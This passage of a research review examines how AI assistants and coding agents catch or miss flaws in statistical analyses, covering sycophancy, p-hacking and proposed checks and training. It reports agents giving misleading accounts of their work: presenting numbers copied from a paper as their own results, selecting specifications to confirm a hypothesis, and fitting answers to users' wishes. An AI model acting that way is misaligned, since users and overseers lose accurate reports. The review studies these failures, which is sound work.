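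The estimate of 86% could be too high. Reviewers judged 166 pairs valid, but in 46 of those they had at first chosen the flawed design. Some may have missed a real flaw that became obvious once they read the explanation. Others may have accepted an explanation that only sounded convincing, a mistake the models also make. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating the first choices as a measure of human ability, because the sample was unusually hard and reviewers could mark a pair as unclear.

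When reviewers did not accept a pair, they usually agreed that the edit changed the method but saw it as a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. This can be hard to settle. In the training-data experiment, for example, someone could reasonably want each combination to get equal practice, and might report the results both ways. Here a good assistant would explain the trade-off and ask what the user wants to learn, rather than declare the design invalid.

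Models also disagree with experts when nobody has planted a flaw. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models judge 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the estimated agreement among people was 77%. The test measures preferences, so a disagreement is not necessarily an error, but the gap suggests that models are still worse than specialists at weighing several considerations at once.

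### From designs to finished analyses

The score of 77.9% does not estimate how often Opus 5 would catch a flaw in a user's work. Removing easy pairs made the test harder than a random selection of flaws would be. But the test was also easier in some ways, because each design had a single planted flaw, came from a clearly written paper and was shown beside a sound version. Ebadian and colleagues regard their accuracies as optimistic for real scientific oversight, where a proposal may have several interacting weaknesses.

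The designs also contain no results. A design can show a handicapped baseline because it states what each method gets. It can show a zero-variance control only if the plan makes one unavoidable, for example by running a baseline 64 times at temperature 0 and counting each run as a separate observation. A standard error used as a standard deviation, or an exaggerated estimate from a small sample, normally shows up only in the results. The paired test is therefore more informative about faults in the comparison itself than about inflated effect sizes.

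Someone reading a design has to judge whether an unequal tuning budget is decisive, and there may be plausible arguments on both sides. Once the analysis is finished, an assistant can often calculate how much a flaw matters, as in the corrections to Dwivedi and Soni's effect size and to Balani and Panda's p-value.

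## Whether an assistant speaks up when the user wants a result

In nearly all the tests described so far, the model's explicit task was to judge an analysis. When a user wants only a result, an assistant has to point out a faulty baseline or an inflated effect without being asked, and sometimes against the user's stated wishes. Most experiments in this area study framing, wording that signals the conclusion or attitude the user wants. Fewer study the simpler case where the data contain something odd and nobody mentions it.

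### Four requests for the same report

In their experiment, Balani and Panda gave a model a summary of statistical results with one of four requests, none of which told it to state anything false. The neutral request was to explain what the data show. The honest one was to say plainly if the results were weak and not to soften or exaggerate anything. Another was to make the most persuasive positive case the evidence allowed, and the harshest was to be extremely sceptical and give only weaknesses.

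Each request was paired with each of four summaries comparing responses written under a special prompt with control responses. One summary showed a genuine effect. Another showed a confounded difference, which disappeared once the analysis controlled for response length. The other two showed no significant effect, one in a sample of 120 and the other in a sample of only 24. The model wrote 30 reports for each combination of request and summary, 480 in all. A model judge that had the correct interpretation flagged every report that drew a wrong conclusion.

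| Summary | Neutral | Honest | Make a positive case | Find only weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Confounded difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No significant effect, small sample | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

Balani and Panda write that two combinations, the 97% and the 100%, account for nearly all the errors. But those two produced 59 of the 88 errors, and harsh criticism of the small sample produced another 21. The honest request did no better than the neutral one. With the small sample, the honest request led to 4 wrong reports and the neutral one to 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35, Fisher's test).

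The small-sample comparison is underpowered, so the 100% figure is directly relevant to that fault. But most of the 30 reports mentioned the sample size and declined to claim the positive effect that the request encouraged. Their mistake was to call the result a clean or credible null. On one measure, the 95% interval ran from −0.171 to 0.024, about twenty times as wide as the interval in the large sample, so the data could not distinguish no effect from an undetected one. A separate check for overly positive reports flagged only 5 of all 480. The model identified the flaw but gave it too little weight. This failure differs from sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to want.

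The 97% can also be read as a result of obedience as well as poor judgement, because the request forbade positive interpretations and a model that obeyed could hardly confirm the effect. The model doubted the genuine effect because of the sample size, the similarity of the effects across task families, and the fact that the same model had served as judge in the study. Balani and Panda count this as an error because they had built a real effect into the summary, but the data were synthetic, and effects that are too uniform can be a sign that nobody measured them.

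The percentages describe repeated runs on four fixed summaries, which labeled each task family's robustness TRUE, FALSE or UNCLEAR. In the confounded summary every label was FALSE, and no report got that summary wrong under any request. Balani and Panda conclude that a confound protects a report from distortion, but the model may simply have read the label, which a real user's spreadsheet doesn't have.

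The judge's marks are also hard to interpret. Its instructions defined a "tone-only" shift as one where the report's conclusion was still essentially correct. But under harsh criticism of the genuine effect, the judge marked all 30 reports as "tone-only" and also marked 29 of them as wrong. Balani and Panda name neither the judge nor the model that wrote the reports, so the results can't be tied to any particular assistant.

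### Stable estimates and changing verdicts

*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested the two coding agents in 640 sessions on four real political science datasets with published null or near-null results, using increasingly strong requests for significance. According to Balani and Panda's summary of the study, both agents kept their estimates stable even when openly asked for a significant result, which they refused as scientific misconduct. But when one rewording presented the same search as legitimate method, the agents systematically tried alternative specifications (choices of variables, sample and model), and the estimates grew most where the research design left the most choices open. The refusals therefore depended on how the request was worded, since the search would have been equally improper either way.

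An agent can also keep its estimates the same but change what it says about them. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent carried out 20 complete analyses with an ordinary request and another 20 with a request to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis.

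| | Runs that supported the hypothesis: ordinary request | Runs that supported it: confirmatory request | Significant estimates in its favour: ordinary request | Significant estimates in its favour: confirmatory request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 23.4% | 24.7% |

Chance does not explain Claude Code's change of verdict. The exact 95% confidence interval for 2 of 20 ends at 32%, and the one for 18 of 20 starts at 68%. Claude Code's estimates changed much less, and about three quarters of them still did not significantly support the hypothesis.

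Claude Code's plans and conclusions show how this happened. With the ordinary request, 10 of its 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, such as accepting the hypothesis only if at least four of six coefficients were negative and significant. With the confirmatory request, only 2 of 20 did. Twelve of the 20 plans for the confirmatory request contained no rule, and at least ten of those twelve runs ended in support of the hypothesis. The agent openly loosened a rule in only three runs, in one case by raising the significance threshold to p = 0.10.

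Telling the agents that they were researchers who believed in the hypothesis had little effect. Claude Code's supporting verdicts rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4, both well within what chance could produce. The explicit instruction to select made the difference, so part of Claude Code's result again reflects obedience. It could have obeyed and still disclosed that most of its estimates showed no clear effect. The study covers one hypothesis and has no faulty baseline, but an assistant given a faulty baseline could easily do the same thing by printing a correct confidence interval in a table and writing a summary that ignores it.

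Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, define intelligence as the capacity to reach the right conclusion from data, and integrity as reaching the same conclusion when only the user's desired result changes. To measure both, they simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, with a merger that raised prices in three of six departments. The true average rise was 4.17% by the end, but a sound analysis that pools all the months after the merger gives about 2%. Fourteen models analysed the data under three requests: to determine the effect, to show that prices rose, and to show that they did not.

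The integrity score is based on how far a model's average estimate falls when the user wants to see no effect. If the average is 2.0% with the neutral request and 0.5% under pressure, the fall is 1.5 / 2.0 = 75%. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models with the neutral request, but all four lowered their estimates sharply under pressure. Allen and Peterson suggest that this is because a model that can analyse the data in many defensible ways has more ways to reach the answer the user would like, and is also better at inferring what that answer is.

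The trade-off is less certain than the pressure effect. A model can earn a high integrity score by being consistently wrong, for instance by estimating 20% under the neutral request and 19% under pressure. Both scores also depend on the same neutral answers, and fourteen models is a small sample for a correlation.

The scoring may explain some of the apparent conflict between these results and the stable estimates in the immigration study. Allen and Peterson count a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If a model calculates a 2% effect in every run but, under pressure, concludes there is no effect in half of them, its average estimate falls to 1% even though its calculations haven't changed.

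### Missing results filled in from the paper

Sometimes the result a user wants can't be produced. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 published studies. The agents had to rerun the original analysis and report a particular number. For ten tasks, the necessary data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so.

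With only the data and code, Claude Code and Codex both recognised all ten impossible tasks in each of three runs. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's success rate on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%. In the failures, the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper and present it as the result of their own analysis, even though no one had pressed them to do so.

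When a confirmatory request asked the agents to choose the analyses that best matched the paper, Claude Code answered correctly 70.0% of the time and Codex 60.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues describe both as substantial declines, from 100% and 90%. But the agents had the paper in this condition too, so the proper baseline for Claude Code is 63.3%. Against that baseline, the wording did Claude Code no visible harm (21 correct answers out of 30, compared with 19), while Codex fell from 27 to 18. Even Codex's decline is uncertain, because there were only ten distinct tasks.

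The same request raised Codex's accuracy over all 221 tasks from 62.1% to 74.1%, mainly because Codex gave up less often when code failed to run. A user who saw only the overall figure would conclude that the pressure had helped. Of these experiments, this one is closest to a simulated baseline, because the agents put a number they had not calculated where a calculated one belonged. Similarly, if a user's control data were missing, an agent could substitute a typical control mean from an earlier paper.

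### Confident findings in pure noise

Even a neutral request can produce a false finding. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behaviours, all random noise, and had Claude Code look for interesting patterns. Claude Code reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019) and supplied a chart. When Kucharski wrote that it had compared a lot of things and asked whether the analysis was robust, Claude Code multiplied the p-value by the number of tests it had run, roughly 25, got 0.475, and withdrew the finding.

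The assistant could evidently apply the principle within seconds, but a user who did not already suspect the problem would have kept the chart.

A new session with the same data produced different findings with equal confidence, including that women reported twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001). This finding would have remained significant after the correction that ruled out the education finding, since multiplying its p-value by 25 gives 0.0025. But in the first session, Claude Code had said that it ran all the group comparisons and that the education result was the strongest. Either it had skipped the comparison of men and women or the later p-value was wrong, and asking an assistant about multiple comparisons would not reveal which.

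The trial is a single anecdote, but *Inference after coding agents* reports the same behaviour in a larger experiment with current models. Four leading agents were asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" from simulated data in which every true effect was zero. They reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, compared with an expected 5% for a test chosen in advance. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

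For comparison, an analyst who runs k independent tests on noise finds at least one significant result with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 54% for 15 tests, 88% for 41 and 98% for 76. The agents' tests were not independent, so these are only rough equivalents. The effect sizes from such a search are entirely noise, not exaggerated estimates of a real effect.

The agents often tried to correct for their own searching, but the corrections didn't work because the agents chose which analyses to count after seeing the data. Suppose an agent glances at 40 relationships, tests the five that look promising and finds a p-value of 0.009. Multiplying by five gives 0.045, which passes the usual 0.05 threshold, but multiplying by 40 gives 0.36. The report shows a corrected p-value, so a reader has no reason to object.

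An agent's description of its own restraint isn't good evidence either. The same paper measures selection by resetting an agent, rerunning it on parts of the data, and recording how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable. GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On a different dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same specification whatever the result.

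### Odd patterns that nobody mentions

In the best-known early test of unprompted noticing, Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher gave students 1,786 records of daily steps and body mass index that form a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Students with specific hypotheses to test were much less likely to notice the gorilla than those free to explore. In *Your AI can’t see gorillas*, chi-raag (2025) gave the same data to ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the open-ended instructions. Both models plotted the data and reported means and correlations, but missed the gorilla.

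ChatGPT and Claude changed their answers when chi-raag told them to look at the plot. ChatGPT called the pattern artistic and unintentional. Claude first noticed that the values stopped abruptly at 15 and 32 for body mass index and at 15,000 steps. After receiving the plot as an image, it concluded that someone had probably generated or heavily processed the data, and warned against drawing conclusions from them. A user with a simulated baseline needs that warning, but chi-raag had to make three requests to get it. Both models are old, and this was one conversation with each.

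Later tests show that models quickly got better at reporting obvious surprises. Posit, which makes data analysis software, built a test called bluffbench in which models plot data that contradict common expectations. In one case, larger diamonds cost less than smaller ones. As of January 2026, none of the tested models had reported this correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 described a strong positive relationship that was not in the plot. By June, *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) described a large jump in scores, and the test was close to saturation.

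Posit (2026) then designed bluffbench2, which resembles ordinary work much more closely. An agent loads a file, makes a few tables and plots, and then draws a plot that contains a subtle fault. The faults include stuck sensors, values filled in along a fitted line, bad joins between tables, and repeated measurements treated as independent. Nobody suggests that anything is wrong. An agent earns a full point for mentioning the fault unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only after being asked something like what it sees in the plot. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 16%.

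Under the scoring rule, an agent that scored 16% volunteered the fault in at most 16% of cases and mentioned it at all in at most 32%. In at least 68% of cases, it failed to mention the fault even after a direct question about the plot. This supports Posit's explanation that the models mostly don't see these faults, rather than see them and keep quiet. When Posit made a fault slightly more visible, models tended to mention it consistently. They also seemed to miss more faults when they had added a fitted line that nobody requested, perhaps because the line draws attention to the trend and away from the points.

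Faults in the data that agents retrieve are also easy to miss. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents with tools that sometimes returned errors or bad data. All five did worst when the tools returned outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without an error message. DeepSeek, the strongest overall, handled 29 of these 40 cases and 76 of the other 80, while Llama handled 13 and 64. In one case, the tool returned 2011 census data for a question about India's current population. Three agents used the 2011 figure, while two read the year and found a newer figure. An assistant that copies a baseline from an earlier study should likewise check its date and look for a newer one.

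No published study appears to measure how often an assistant volunteers that a control group has zero variance or was simulated. Bluffbench2 comes closest because it includes stuck sensors and filled-in values, but its score combines all types of fault, and Posit reports no false alarm rate. The 16% could be too high or too low for the faulty reading test. An agent would probably notice ten identical 50s more often than that, but if the invented scores varied realistically, an agent that relied on plots would have almost no chance of noticing them.

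### When to interrupt

An assistant sometimes has good reason to stay quiet. The user may know that the ten 50s are placeholders and want only to see how the chart will look. Warnings also take attention, and many are wrong. Because models often recommended major revisions to methods that were sound, Furtmann and Gerard advise people to evaluate each concern before accepting that a flaw exists, which takes time.

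A simple calculation shows when a suspected fault is worth mentioning. Let p be the probability that the fault is real and the user doesn't know about it, L the loss if nobody mentions it, and c the downside of giving the warning. The assistant should speak up when p × L is greater than c. If reading the warning takes a minute and a false result would waste an eight-hour day, that means speaking up whenever p exceeds 1 in 480. This threshold would have the assistant speak up nearly always, but c rises with every useless warning because users stop reading them, so the assistant has to choose its warnings by how much each fault would change the result.

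The wording of a warning also affects how much it burdens the user. An assistant can ask, "All ten baseline scores are 50. Did someone measure them?" This accuses nobody, and a user who knows can answer in a few seconds. A user who doesn't know learns that the scores need checking, whereas Kucharski had to know what to ask to get a retraction.

The user's knowledge also matters less when other people will read the text. If an assistant drafts the results section of a paper, the journal's readers won't see the conversation in which the user explained the placeholders. The draft itself has to say that the baseline scores are assumed, because a warning in the chat reaches only the user, who already knows.

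Some users say they want an advocate. Allen and Peterson argue that an assistant can present findings charitably, add caveats and propose other analyses, as long as the user's wishes don't change the estimates, the significance or the choice of method. In Balani and Panda's experiment, for example, scores rose slightly, from 0.750 to 0.792. An assistant could offer that as a reason to run a larger study while stating that 24 observations can't settle whether the effect exists.

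An assistant can more easily choose when to raise a problem if the user is present. During open-ended analysis, Posit's assistant runs a few pieces of code at a time, then summarises what it found and suggests what to do next, so it can ask about the data at that point. An agent that works alone for hours has to decide whether to stop. It could leave the p-value that Balani and Panda calculated from a control of 0 out of 30 for a note at the end, because correcting it doesn't change the conclusion. It should stop if it finds ten invented baseline scores, because the course has no effect size to report without a measured baseline.

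## Instructions and checks that help without retraining

People who use an assistant, or build a product on one, usually can't retrain the model, but they can change the wording of a request, how much the model reasons before answering, and which calculations must run before it writes a report. The evidence for these changes comes from experiments on research flaws in general, causal questions and matters of opinion. None of the experiments measured the effect on degenerate baselines alone.

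### Telling the model what to look for

Ebadian and colleagues tested whether hints help models choose between a sound experiment design and a flawed one. They gave Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro four kinds of help on 896 pairs that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5 or Opus 4.7 had failed in the main test.

| Help | What the model receives | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw disclosed | A note that one design has a deliberate flaw, and a request to find it | Higher than with no help, for both models |
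| Category disclosed | The same note, plus the type of flaw, such as "unfair comparison" | The largest additional gain, for both models |
| Separate reviews | Three reviewers' critiques of each design, sorted by severity, with no mention of a planted flaw | Higher than with no help, especially for Opus 4.7 |
| All of these | The note, the category and the reviews | The best result for Opus 4.7, but no clear further gain for Gemini |

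The gains suggest that the models could recognise many of the flaws they had missed. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the pairs were selected for earlier failures and the models would probably have solved a few on a second attempt without help. Luck doesn't explain why naming the category of flaw helped more than saying only that there was a flaw.

The first two hints are useful for diagnosing why models fail, but users can't give them because they don't know whether their analysis has a flaw. In the test, one design in each pair always had a flaw, so the note was always true and the model could not raise a false alarm about a sound pair. If one in ten real analyses has a serious flaw, the same note would be false nine times out of ten, and a model that acted on it would keep looking until it found something to report. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error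 Detection* (2026) describes a similar problem with grammar errors. Some of its requests overstated or understated the number of errors in a passage by two, and this kind of framing distorted the models' counts.

Separate reviews are closer to what a developer could use. One session could write a critique of the analysis, and another could read it before writing the conclusion. But Opus 4.7 and Gemini had reviews of both designs, and a user normally has only one.

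More reasoning also helps. On 1,000 pairs, Ebadian and colleagues varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Accuracy rose with effort for every model they tested this way, but the gains shrank at higher settings. The choice of model often mattered more. Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their best. The setting names are also a poor guide to the amount of reasoning, since the GPT and Gemini models at "low" effort produced roughly ten times as much text as Opus 4.7.

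### From a hint to a checklist

A checklist can narrow the search as a category hint does, without claiming that anything is wrong. For the faults in this report, it could ask:

- Could the baseline values have varied?
- Where did each baseline value come from?
- Did every method get a comparable chance to do well?
- Is the denominator of the effect size a standard deviation?
- How many of the observations are independent?

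The assistant must be free to answer "no problem" or "not stated", and it should cite the row, file or sentence that supports each answer. The list of questions should also be short, because each question adds a chance of a false alarm. If each of eight questions independently raised a false alarm in 5% of sound analyses, 34% of sound analyses (1 − 0.95⁸) would get at least one.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested a simple instruction of this kind. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 papers containing 145 planted errors. They found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary request and 22.2% when the request also told them to compare the abstract's numbers with the results and the text with the figures.

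A user could add that instruction to any request, but it pointed to places where Alharbi had planted many of the errors, so it was partly a category hint. Alharbi also tested it only on papers with planted errors, so the experiment doesn't show how many extra false alarms the instruction causes. Even with the instruction, the models missed 78% of the errors.

Models fill in checklists more accurately when the paper states the answer explicitly. *CheckSupport* (2026) reports an overall accuracy of 88.0% for a tool that completes journals' reporting checklists. Most mistakes involved methods that a paper only implied or described across several sections. This is a concern for simulated baselines, because a paper may not state explicitly that nobody measured the control group.

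A detailed rubric may not be enough either. Ebadian and colleagues tried writing a fixed rubric for each experiment before models scored its designs one at a time, but the models still did worse than when they compared designs side by side.

### Questions instead of statements

Rewording a statement as a question makes a model less sycophantic, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*. In the full paper, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each of 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics into ten matching statements. Some statements were plain, while others began with words such as "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them, and two model judges scored each response for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

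Responses to questions scored near zero for sycophancy, while responses to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the 15-point scale. Sycophancy also rose as the user sounded more certain.

Dubois and colleagues then compared three ways to reduce sycophancy in responses to statements. Their estimates imply that the odds of a higher sycophancy score fell by a factor of about 5.4 when a separate model rewrote the statement as a question and passed on only the question, about 2.6 when the responding model did the rewriting itself before answering, and about 1.9 when the model was instructed not to be sycophantic.

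The first remedy may have worked best because the responding model never saw the user's opinion. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), 106 models answered yes or no to questions about personal choices, such as a name for a cat. Stating a preference ("I've settled on Luna") before asking "Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

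For the reading test, a user could replace "The new course clearly works, so write up the effect" with "What can these data show about the new course?" Asking "How large was the course's effect?" would be less neutral because it assumes there was one.

Neither experiment involved data analysis or tasks with correct answers, so the results don't show that neutral questions help models find more faults. Neutral wording removes one reason to agree with the user, but agents that received neutral requests still missed stuck sensors and reported patterns in pure noise.

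### Why "be brutally critical" is a poor remedy

Harsh instructions can make a model reject sound work. In one case, they led a model to dismiss a genuine effect in 29 of 30 reports. Such instructions tell the model to object more often but not what to check.

Suppose a model gives each analysis a suspicion score. Sound analyses average 0, flawed ones average 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the model objects whenever the score exceeds 1, its hit rate is 50% and its false alarm rate is 16%. A harsh instruction that lowers the threshold to −0.5 raises the hit rate to 93% and the false alarm rate to 69%. A useful check instead widens the gap between flawed and sound analyses. If it raises the flawed analyses' average score to 2, the original threshold gives a hit rate of 84%, and the false alarm rate stays at 16%.

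Milder instructions about attitude are unreliable too. Telling the model not to be sycophantic helped in the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, but *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), which covers six models, reports that such an instruction can make sycophancy worse. "Check whether anyone measured the baseline" is a better instruction because the user can verify whether the assistant did it.

### Having the model run code

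Calculations can help because models sometimes respond to the names in a dataset instead of the numbers. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave three models data on a drink and its effect on health. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that the drink was beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", although the data were the same.

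In their main test, Du and colleagues asked five models questions about simulated data containing common traps in causal analysis. The models either answered directly from the data or wrote and ran code, then interpreted the output. In the easiest questions, the researchers named the variable that could distort the analysis and explained how to adjust for it. They gave no hints in the hardest questions. The table shows the average scores out of 100 across the five models.

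| | Answering directly | Writing and running code |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest questions, with detailed hints | 43 | 48 |
| Hardest questions, with no hints | 12 | 19 |

Code raised the scores, but the hints raised them much more. Part of the hints' effect may come from the marking, since the easiest questions also described what a complete answer should contain. Still, the pattern fits the results for category hints, because code helps only if the model knows what to calculate.

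Running code raised every model's overall average, by between 1 and 9 points. But scores fell in 11 of the 30 combinations of five models and six problem types. For example, o4-mini improved from 37 to 62 on misleading associations but dropped from 38 to 25 on working out which variable causes which. All five models are now old, and none of the traps was a degenerate baseline.

Newer models can also recompute published effect sizes. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the data and one claim from each of 180 studies. The model wrote and ran its own analysis five times per study and was forbidden to copy the published statistic. It produced a usable effect size for 169 studies. Its average estimate was within 0.05 of the published Cohen's d in 24% of them and within 0.20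 in 50%.

Human analysts had already examined 82 of these studies. For those, the model came within 0.05 of the published d 40% of the time, compared with 28% for the analysts. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an error. The model wasn't necessarily more accurate than the analysts, who were free to choose their own methods. An assistant that objected whenever its estimate differed from the published d by more than 0.05 would have objected to 76% of the 169 studies. For some of those, its estimate would have come from a later replication's data because the original data were unavailable.

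Recomputing an effect size from a user's own data is much easier, because the assistant can see which rows and formula the user chose. If it uses the same ones, its result should match the user's except for rounding.

Instructing the model to be sceptical or supportive made little difference to the effects it recomputed. Its estimates came within 0.05 of the published value in 28% of studies with sceptical instructions and in 24% with supportive ones. Both sets of instructions also required a fair test and a single analysis, which probably limited their influence.

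Automated recomputation can itself inflate effects. Holtdirk and colleagues excluded 20 of 6,300 runs because Cohen's d was above 10 in absolute value. In nine of them, the model had run a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on five observations and obtained W = 15, but reported the 15 as a z-score. The conversion gave a d of about 40,000. For five observations, 15 is the highest possible value of W (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), and its two-sided p-value is 0.0625, which isn't significant.

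In another nine runs, the conversion used the wrong degrees of freedom. For a comparison of two equal groups, d is 2t / √df, so a t of 6 with 100 degrees of freedom gives d = 1.2. With 1 degree of freedom, it gives d = 12. A limit of 10 on d would catch that mistake but miss it when t is 4, which gives d = 8. Comparing d with the p-value and sample size is safer than checking only for very large values.

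### A routine to run before writing the report

The proposed routine below combines the checklist with calculations. It is based on the evidence above, but no published experiment has tested it as a whole.

```
1. For each group:
      count the observations and the distinct values
      if there is only one distinct value:
         FLAG "constant group"

2. For each control value:
      trace its source: measured, copied, calculated,
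      assumed or unknown
      if the source is not "measured":
         FLAG "baseline may not be measured"

3. From the raw data:
      compute the difference in means, each group's
      standard deviation, and d
      if either standard deviation is 0:
         FLAG "do not report d"
      if d differs from the reported d:
         FLAG "check the denominator"

4. From d and the number of independent observations:
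      compute t and p
      if they differ from the reported values:
         FLAG "statistics do not match"

5. Choose the smallest effect that would matter:
      compute the power to detect it
      if power is below 80%:
         FLAG "underpowered"

6. For each FLAG:
      correct the problem, justify the choice, or ask the user
      until then, keep the affected number out of the conclusion
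```

Step 4 assumes two independent groups, so a paired design needs a different formula. Step 6 is there because models often identify a flaw and then produce a conclusion that doesn't account for it.

Suppose the routine runs on the reading test in which someone filled the baseline column with ten 50s. The user has written in a draft that the new course had "a very large effect (d = 1.41, p = 0.005)".

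| Step | Result | Flag? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distinct values | New course: 9 among 10 scores. Baseline: 1 among 10 | Yes |
| 2. Sources | New course: test records. Baseline: a line in the script that enters 50 | Yes |
| 3. Effect size | Standard deviations 6 and 0, pooled 4.24, so d = 6 / 4.24 = 1.41, as reported | Yes, because one standard deviation is 0 |
| 4. t and p | t = 1.41 × √(10 / 2) = 3.16 and p = 0.005, as reported | No |
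| 5. Power | 18% for a gain of 3 points | Yes |

The reported statistics are consistent with one another, so an assistant that checked only the arithmetic would approve the draft. If the invented scores had varied, only step 2 would have flagged the baseline.

The power calculation uses the new course's standard deviation of 6. With the pooled value of 4.24, power would appear to be 32%, so the constant baseline inflates the study's apparent power as well as the apparent effect size. For 80% power to detect a 3-point gain, the user would need about 64 students in each group.

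The assistant should remove the effect size and p-value from the draft and ask where the 50 came from. If it was a placeholder, the user has to wait for the real scores. If it was a guess, there is no baseline, and the user has to drop the comparison.

If 50 is a published national average, the user can compare the ten new-course scores with that fixed value. The scores have a mean of 56, with a 95% interval from 51.7 to 60.3, and the p-value is 0.012. The user could then report that these students scored above the national average, but not that the course was the reason, because they may have been better readers from the start.

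### What code can and cannot settle

A script can count distinct values or recompute d without error if it reads the right columns and uses the right formula. Interpreting the result often requires knowing how the researchers ran the study.

| Possible fault | What code can establish | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-variance control | Every recorded value is the same | Whether the values could have differed |
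| Simulated baseline | A script generated or filled in the values | Whether someone measured the values in an imported file, and whether simulation suits the question |
| Wrong denominator | The reported d doesn't follow from the data | Which standard deviation suits the question |
| Underpowered comparison | The power to detect a chosen effect | Which effect would matter, and which observations are independent |
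| Handicapped baseline | Recorded tuning budgets or settings differ | Whether the difference could explain the result |

A constant control shows why both columns are necessary. Ten zeros may come from a parsing failure or a floor effect, and the count of distinct values is 1 either way. To tell which it is, someone has to read a few of the original answers, and the assistant can often do this if it has access.

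Developers can run the calculations automatically with a fixed script, so that the model can't skip them or write a faulty version. The judgements are harder to automate. In an experiment on reproducing published social science results, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) found that teams led by AI did worse than teams that used it as an aid. For now, it makes sense for the script to flag possible problems and for someone who knows how the data were collected to decide what to do about them.

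## Training models to catch these faults

A script can flag a constant column every time, but the assistant still has to decide whether the flag matters and whether to tell the user. Training can change those decisions. Researchers have trained models to run statistical tests, find bugs in code and notice misquoted tables. None of the studies below trained a model specifically on zero-variance controls or inflated effect sizes, so the training set proposed later in this section combines tested and untested parts.

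### Why human ratings can reward agreement

Developers commonly train assistants on human preferences. People compare two answers and choose the one they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning makes the assistant more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined such comparisons and found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred. They also found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one.

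Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a mild preference among raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an agreeable reply, in which the assistant calls the new reading course very effective, to one in which it asks where the ten baseline scores of 50 came from. A standard reward model scores the agreeable reply higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. In the usual theory, reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of that reply by e^(0.41 / β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. With β = 0.1, a model that initially gave each reply half the time would give the agreeable one 98% of the time.

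Raters also can't reward a catch they don't recognise as correct. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had people compare critiques of code. The raters agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug to check the critiques against.

Training on questions with known answers avoids this problem. In *ReCrit* (2026), a model answers a science question and then faces criticism of its answer. It is rewarded for correcting a wrong answer or keeping a right one, and penalised for giving up a right answer when the criticism is unsupported. This training raised accuracy after criticism for models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The questions had fixed answers, so the result doesn't show that the models would resist a user who wants a large effect.

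### Training agents to run the right test

In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models to choose and run hypothesis tests. They used a language model to write simulation programs for 27 statistical methods. They produced 8,642 tasks by varying the scenario, sample size, effect size, wording and random seed. For each task, a program generated the data, ran the appropriate test, and stored the p-value and conclusion as a hidden answer.

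Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had passed a check against the hidden answers. In reinforcement learning, it made eight attempts at each task, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average. The reward was:

0.9 × e^(−|z − z*|) + 0.1 if the conclusion is right

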